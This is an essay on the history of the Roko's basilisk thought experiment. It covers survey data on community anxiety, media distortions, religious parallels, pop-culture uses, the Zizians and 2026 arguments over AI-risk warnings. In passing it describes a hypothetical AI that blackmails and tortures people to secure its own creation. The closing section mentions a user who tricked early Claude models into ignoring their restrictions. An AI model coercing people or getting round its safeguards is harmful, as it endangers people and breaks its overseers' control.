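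A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article about LessWrong. It described an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it, and commented, "Yes they really do believe that." With discussion banned on LessWrong, worried readers began emailing RationalWiki's editors for help. One editor started a separate article because answering people individually took too much work, and later reported that the emails had stopped. The article had a section for people worried about the basilisk, with counterarguments and advice on finding a therapist.

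RationalWiki's account also contained mistakes. According to the Alignment Forum article, RationalWiki's editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI when he was criticising them. LessWrong's users could not easily correct this while their site banned the subject, so for several years the main public account of the affair came from a site run by sceptics. In a 2016 survey, 323 people said they had read the argument in Roko's post and 314 said they had read it on RationalWiki. Since the post was up for only a few hours, many of the 323 had probably read a copy.

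### How many people were frightened?

The first known case of distress is the anonymous person at SIAI whose nightmares Roko mentioned. We have only Roko's word for the nightmares, which began before he posted anything. Yudkowsky referred to other readers in his notice but did not say how many. Roko was plainly upset by December. The emails to RationalWiki are better evidence that the fear spread beyond a few people at SIAI, though the site's editors gave no total. The editors also reported that some LessWrong users had tried to work out how to erase traces of themselves so that a future AI could not reconstruct them.

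Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and longtime LessWrong user, thought outsiders exaggerated the reaction to the basilisk. "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously," Gwern wrote, adding that people who made confident claims about the basilisk's victims did not seem to know any. Michael Anissimov, SIAI's former advocacy director, was one prominent exception. He said in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously.

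The best numbers come from the survey run from 24 March to 1 May 2016. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) reports 3,083 respondents, many of whom no longer read LessWrong regularly. Of the 1,606 who answered a question about whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 142 (8.8 per cent) said yes, 189 (11.8 per cent) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said no.

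Most of the worry was brief. The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about the basilisk:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| A few seconds or a minute | 535 |
| An hour | 176 |
| One to three days | 68 |
| A week or more | 25 |

The organisers calculated that 93.8 per cent of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but this figure includes the 714 who had never worried. Without them, it is 88 per cent. The answers are also hard to reconcile, since 804 people reported at least a few seconds of worry but only 331 had admitted to any anxiety. Some of the 804 may have counted time spent thinking about the argument as worry. At the time of the survey, 29 people said they were currently worried, and 60 more said they were but that they worried about everything.

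People did not have to believe in the basilisk to worry about it. Only 75 respondents (5.1 per cent) called Roko's argument correct, and eight of them had said earlier in the survey that they did not know what the basilisk was. More respondents (253) thought such ideas were dangerous because they made everybody involved look foolish. Anxiety about the basilisk was more strongly associated with anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder than with autism.

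Critics suspected that SIAI, by then renamed MIRI, made money from the fear. Survey respondents who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to worry about the basilisk. Those who called the argument correct gave only about 5 per cent of the money that respondents reported donating, in line with their share of respondents.

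The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages are not a reliable estimate for all LessWrong users, let alone those in 2010. People who had been badly frightened might have left the community or avoided the questions. Few respondents seem to have skipped only the basilisk questions, though, since just eight declined to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the next question, which was about depression.

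## How did the idea spread, and what has it been used for?

On 17 July 2014, the online magazine Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". People outside LessWrong were already discussing the basilisk. A month earlier, a commenter in the MetaFilter thread *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014) had accused LessWrong's users of worshipping leaders, scriptures and "techno-Gods". But Slate had a much wider readership, and critics of AI research were still quoting Auerbach twelve years later.

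Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, the idea had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. This is a stronger claim than the "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" in Yudkowsky's deletion notice. Auerbach also suggested that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, complained in 2015 that Auerbach had ignored how many LessWrong users, if any, believed the argument. The 2016 survey supports Bensinger's complaint, since only about one respondent in twenty called the argument correct. It gives little support to the remark about autism, because worry about the basilisk was more closely associated with anxiety disorders than with autism.

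Auerbach's better point was that the danger lay in accepting the decision theory behind the basilisk, whether or not anybody ever builds such an AI. Someone who believes that a threat can reach them just because they can predict it may lose sleep or money over a machine that will never exist. This is correct but incomplete. It helps explain why telling frightened people that the AI was unlikely didn't always reassure them, but the same theory also implies that people should refuse to comply. Those most at risk are therefore the people who accept that an AI might predict them but forget that it would also predict their refusal.

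In November 2014, Randall Munroe's popular webcomic xkcd ran a strip about an AI in a box that turns out to want to stay there. The text that appears when a reader hovers over the picture contains a short version of the many-gods objection, in which Munroe jokes about building an AI that would torment everyone who failed to make fun of people who worry about the basilisk.

LessWrong users discussed the xkcd comic in a thread titled *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, where one wrote, "You've been rokorolled." Another wanted MIRI to sell plush basilisks, arguing that nobody can keep mocking you for being terrified of something you sell as a toy. Others were concerned that people who searched for the name would find RationalWiki's article first, and that LessWrong had no page of its own.

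Yudkowsky wrote twelve paragraphs attacking RationalWiki on the comic's Reddit forum, although nobody there had mentioned RationalWiki. The moderators removed his comment and later restored an edited version. He had also removed several people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, including some who had taken part in threads about the Slate article. He said he had been banning everybody who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were a legitimate target. One user drafted the reply they wished he had written, which began by cheerfully admitting that the whole thing was "kind of a mess".

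### From a warning to a demand

Bensinger's main complaint was that journalists had the argument backwards. Roko asserted that if somebody built an AI that follows CEV, it would torment donors who gave too little. He found this intolerable and concluded that nobody should build the AI. The usual retelling keeps Roko's premise but assumes that somebody will build the AI, and concludes that anyone who wants to avoid being tormented should start helping.

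The mistake matters because it changes the accusation against LessWrong. Bensinger pointed out that using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

Bensinger blamed RationalWiki's editors for the claim that the basilisk was used to get people to accept futurist ideas or even donate money. He said nobody had ever cited an example of such use. He thought other outlets had then picked up the claim, and gave examples from Outer Places and from Business Insider, whose moral was "You better help the robots make the world a better place". He called the process "citogenesis", Munroe's word for the way a false claim acquires sources as people repeat it.

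Bensinger offered this history as a reconstruction and did not show that any particular journalist had copied another. Journalists could easily have made the same mistake independently, because a threat is easy to mistake for a demand and Roko himself had added to the confusion by telling donors how to escape punishment with a lottery ticket.

The reversed version kept spreading after the record was corrected in 2015. In 2018, The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presented Roko's question as a dilemma in which helping the AI makes humanity obsolete and not helping may bring eternal punishment. It left out the option of building a different AI, which was what Roko recommended. In Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko’s Basilisk* (2020), the AI threatens to clone you and torture the clone unless you do "the right thing" and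 build it. The same blogger described the idea as a meme for mocking LessWrong and said it wasn't clear how seriously anybody had taken it.

Some retellings also confused who said what. An article on the popular science site IFLScience attributes Roko's sentences about the colleague with nightmares to Yudkowsky and runs them into his furious reply. A reader would conclude that LessWrong's founder was vouching for the nightmares. Other retellings gave the AI more powers. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* mentions offshoots in which it invents time travel and abducts you from your own past.

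### Hell and Pascal's wager

Auerbach wrote that, for Yudkowsky and many of LessWrong's users, the singularity brings about "the machine equivalent of God itself". The anthropologist Beth Singler examines such religious parallels in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, where she treats the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who do not regard them as religious. She argues that the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and that expecting the singularity to be a being with a will of its own is an example of implicit religion. She finds this significant because these communities say they want to perfect human rationality, which they define in opposition to religion.

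Her sources include RationalWiki's copy of Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 and 2014, and threads from a Reddit forum about the basilisk, where somebody proposed in 2015 to slay it with a mirror. These sources are useful for studying how people talked about the idea, but we can't use them to estimate how many believed it. People who post on a forum about the basilisk are also unlikely to be typical of LessWrong.

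West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) calls the basilisk the story of "a vengeful God casting you into hell, nothing more, nothing less". That fits the popular version, in which an all-powerful being brings you back after death to suffer. It fits Roko's version less well, because his AI isn't angry with anyone and punishes people only to raise money. Believers who think sinners deserve hell, by contrast, don't need it to deter anyone.

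Pascal's wager is a closer match, at least where Roko offset a tiny probability with 10^50 future lives. But Pascal's gambler has to make himself believe in God, and as The Conversation noted, it is unclear whether a belief adopted for convenience would count. Roko's donor only has to give money. More importantly, the gambler's decision doesn't affect whether God exists, whereas Roko's AI will exist only if people build it, which Roko was asking them not to do.

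Ignorance also plays a different part. The Last Word on Nothing compares the basilisk to "the deal offered by most religions", but missionaries generally want people to hear about the deal. In Sci Phi Journal's *Roko’s Wager* (2022), a short story set after the AI has arrived, the narrator recalls that believers had to keep the message to themselves, and calls this "reverse-evangelism". (The contrast is not complete, because some Christians hold that God will not condemn people who never had a chance to hear the gospel.)

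People have compared the basilisk to a game as well as to religion. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes someone who called it a grown-up version of The Game, a playground joke in which everyone who knows about The Game is playing it and loses whenever they think of it. Unlike the comparison to hell, this one captures the idea that people are safe until someone tells them about the basilisk.

### Rococo Basilisk

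In 2015, the Canadian musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". She said that an artificial intelligence would torture the character for eternity, but that the character was "also kind of like Marie Antoinette". Three years later, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, whom Roko had mentioned in his original post, thought of the same pun on rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style. He looked it up, found that Grimes had already used it, and contacted her. Grimes said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke.

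Grimes and Elon Musk appeared together at the Met Gala in May 2018, and magazines explained the basilisk to readers of celebrity news. Vice ran its explanation under a headline about the couple. Grimes used the idea again in publicity for "We Appreciate Power", promising that future AI overlords would be "less likely to delete your offspring" if you listened to the song. The joke reverses the argument by offering mercy to those who serve the AI instead of threatening those who don't. In the same year, a play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran in a Methodist church as part of a fringe festival in Washington.

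"Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, also refers to the thought experiment. In it, a games journalist spends decades looking after a colony of digital creatures and helping it become more powerful. He serves the AI out of devotion, without the blackmail described in Roko's argument.

### The Zizians

The basilisk also came up in reporting on the Zizians, a small group that split from the wider rationalist community around LessWrong. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes them as a sect that began living on tugboats and says its members have been linked to six deaths. In 2025, The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, the group's namesake, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted a blog post in which LaSota recalled coming to believe that if she persisted in trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would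 torture her until the end of the universe.

LaSota's scenario is almost the reverse of Roko's, in which one friendly AI punishes people who did too little to bring it about. She feared that many unfriendly AIs would punish her for doing too much to stop them. Giving in to that threat would mean abandoning the cause rather than donating more to it. The objections to Roko's argument also apply to hers, since she too could only guess what the AIs would do.

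The blog post is evidence that this kind of fear could take hold of a person, but it does not explain the group's alleged crimes. LaSota was describing her own state of mind, which is little evidence of what other members believed, and the fear itself gives no reason for violence against anybody. Anna Salamon, by then director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, told the Times that people around her expected AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody. She thought this all-or-nothing outlook was already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Her remark also applies to many people who never thought about the basilisk.

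### A stick to beat the worriers with

*What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), an essay by Albert Burneko in Defector, opens with the basilisk. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years. Burneko published his essay in response the next day.

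Burneko gives the reversed version, in which it is wise to help create the AI. He thinks most people in the industry who issue such warnings want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to build it. He thinks the basilisk uses the same trick to get people to treat an imagined future as settled and obey it, instead of deciding together what they will allow.

This is a fair criticism of the argument Burneko describes. Without knowing it, he also agrees with Roko, who wanted people to consider a possible AI and refuse to build it. His complaint about researchers who predict extinction and keep going to work deserves an answer too, but it would be just as strong without the basilisk. Coxon is an awkward example for Burneko because, according to Duncan, Coxon left the company two months before his shares in it vested and gave them up.

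Carl Brown, who makes the Internet of Bugs videos about software, discussed the basilisk while attacking *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. West Coast Stat Views reprinted the passage in July 2026. Brown conceded that some "doomers" reject every version of the basilisk. He still thought the story showed how much power rationalists attribute to a superintelligence, and that it influences people's ideas about AI even when they are told not to take it seriously.

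Brown is right that the basilisk came out of a community that expects superintelligence to be extremely powerful. RationalWiki's editors make the related point that LessWrong rejects the conclusion but keeps most of the premises. A critic can reasonably ask whether people who once frightened themselves with a tiny probability and enormous stakes are doing it again. They can also count Yudkowsky's handling of the post against his judgement, as many people on LessWrong did.

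None of this shows that people who worry about AI believe in the basilisk. LessWrong's own wiki entry on *Roko's basilisk* records that the site's users broadly rejected the argument. The warnings about AI don't depend on it either. People usually fear that an AI pursuing some other goal would kill people along the way, and they can fear that while thinking that acausal blackmail is nonsense and that a simulation of you is somebody else. Hubinger's figure is also far higher than one in a billion, so a critic would have to show that his estimate of the danger is wrong.

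Duncan argues that judging the warnings requires understanding the subculture they come from. The subculture's history is a reason to check its members' claims more carefully, or to want other people to check them, but it doesn't show whether the claims are true.

People who work with AI every day also use the name, though less seriously. In a November 2026 post, *Basilisk-lite*, datawitch discussed acquaintances who avoid AI models because future ones might resent how people treat today's. Datawitch had sworn at early versions of Anthropic's model Claude and tricked them into ignoring their restrictions, and later asked newer versions to read the transcripts. Claude Mythos called the trickery "a real wrong" but was more forgiving about the swearing. From experiences like this, datawitch concluded that the fear was "massively overstated". One user's chat logs are weak evidence about what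 future models will do, but this worry, unlike Roko's, is about things people have done to existing models. It also doesn't require anyone to fund the AI's creation, and the worst that datawitch's acquaintances seem to expect is that future models will hold a grudge.
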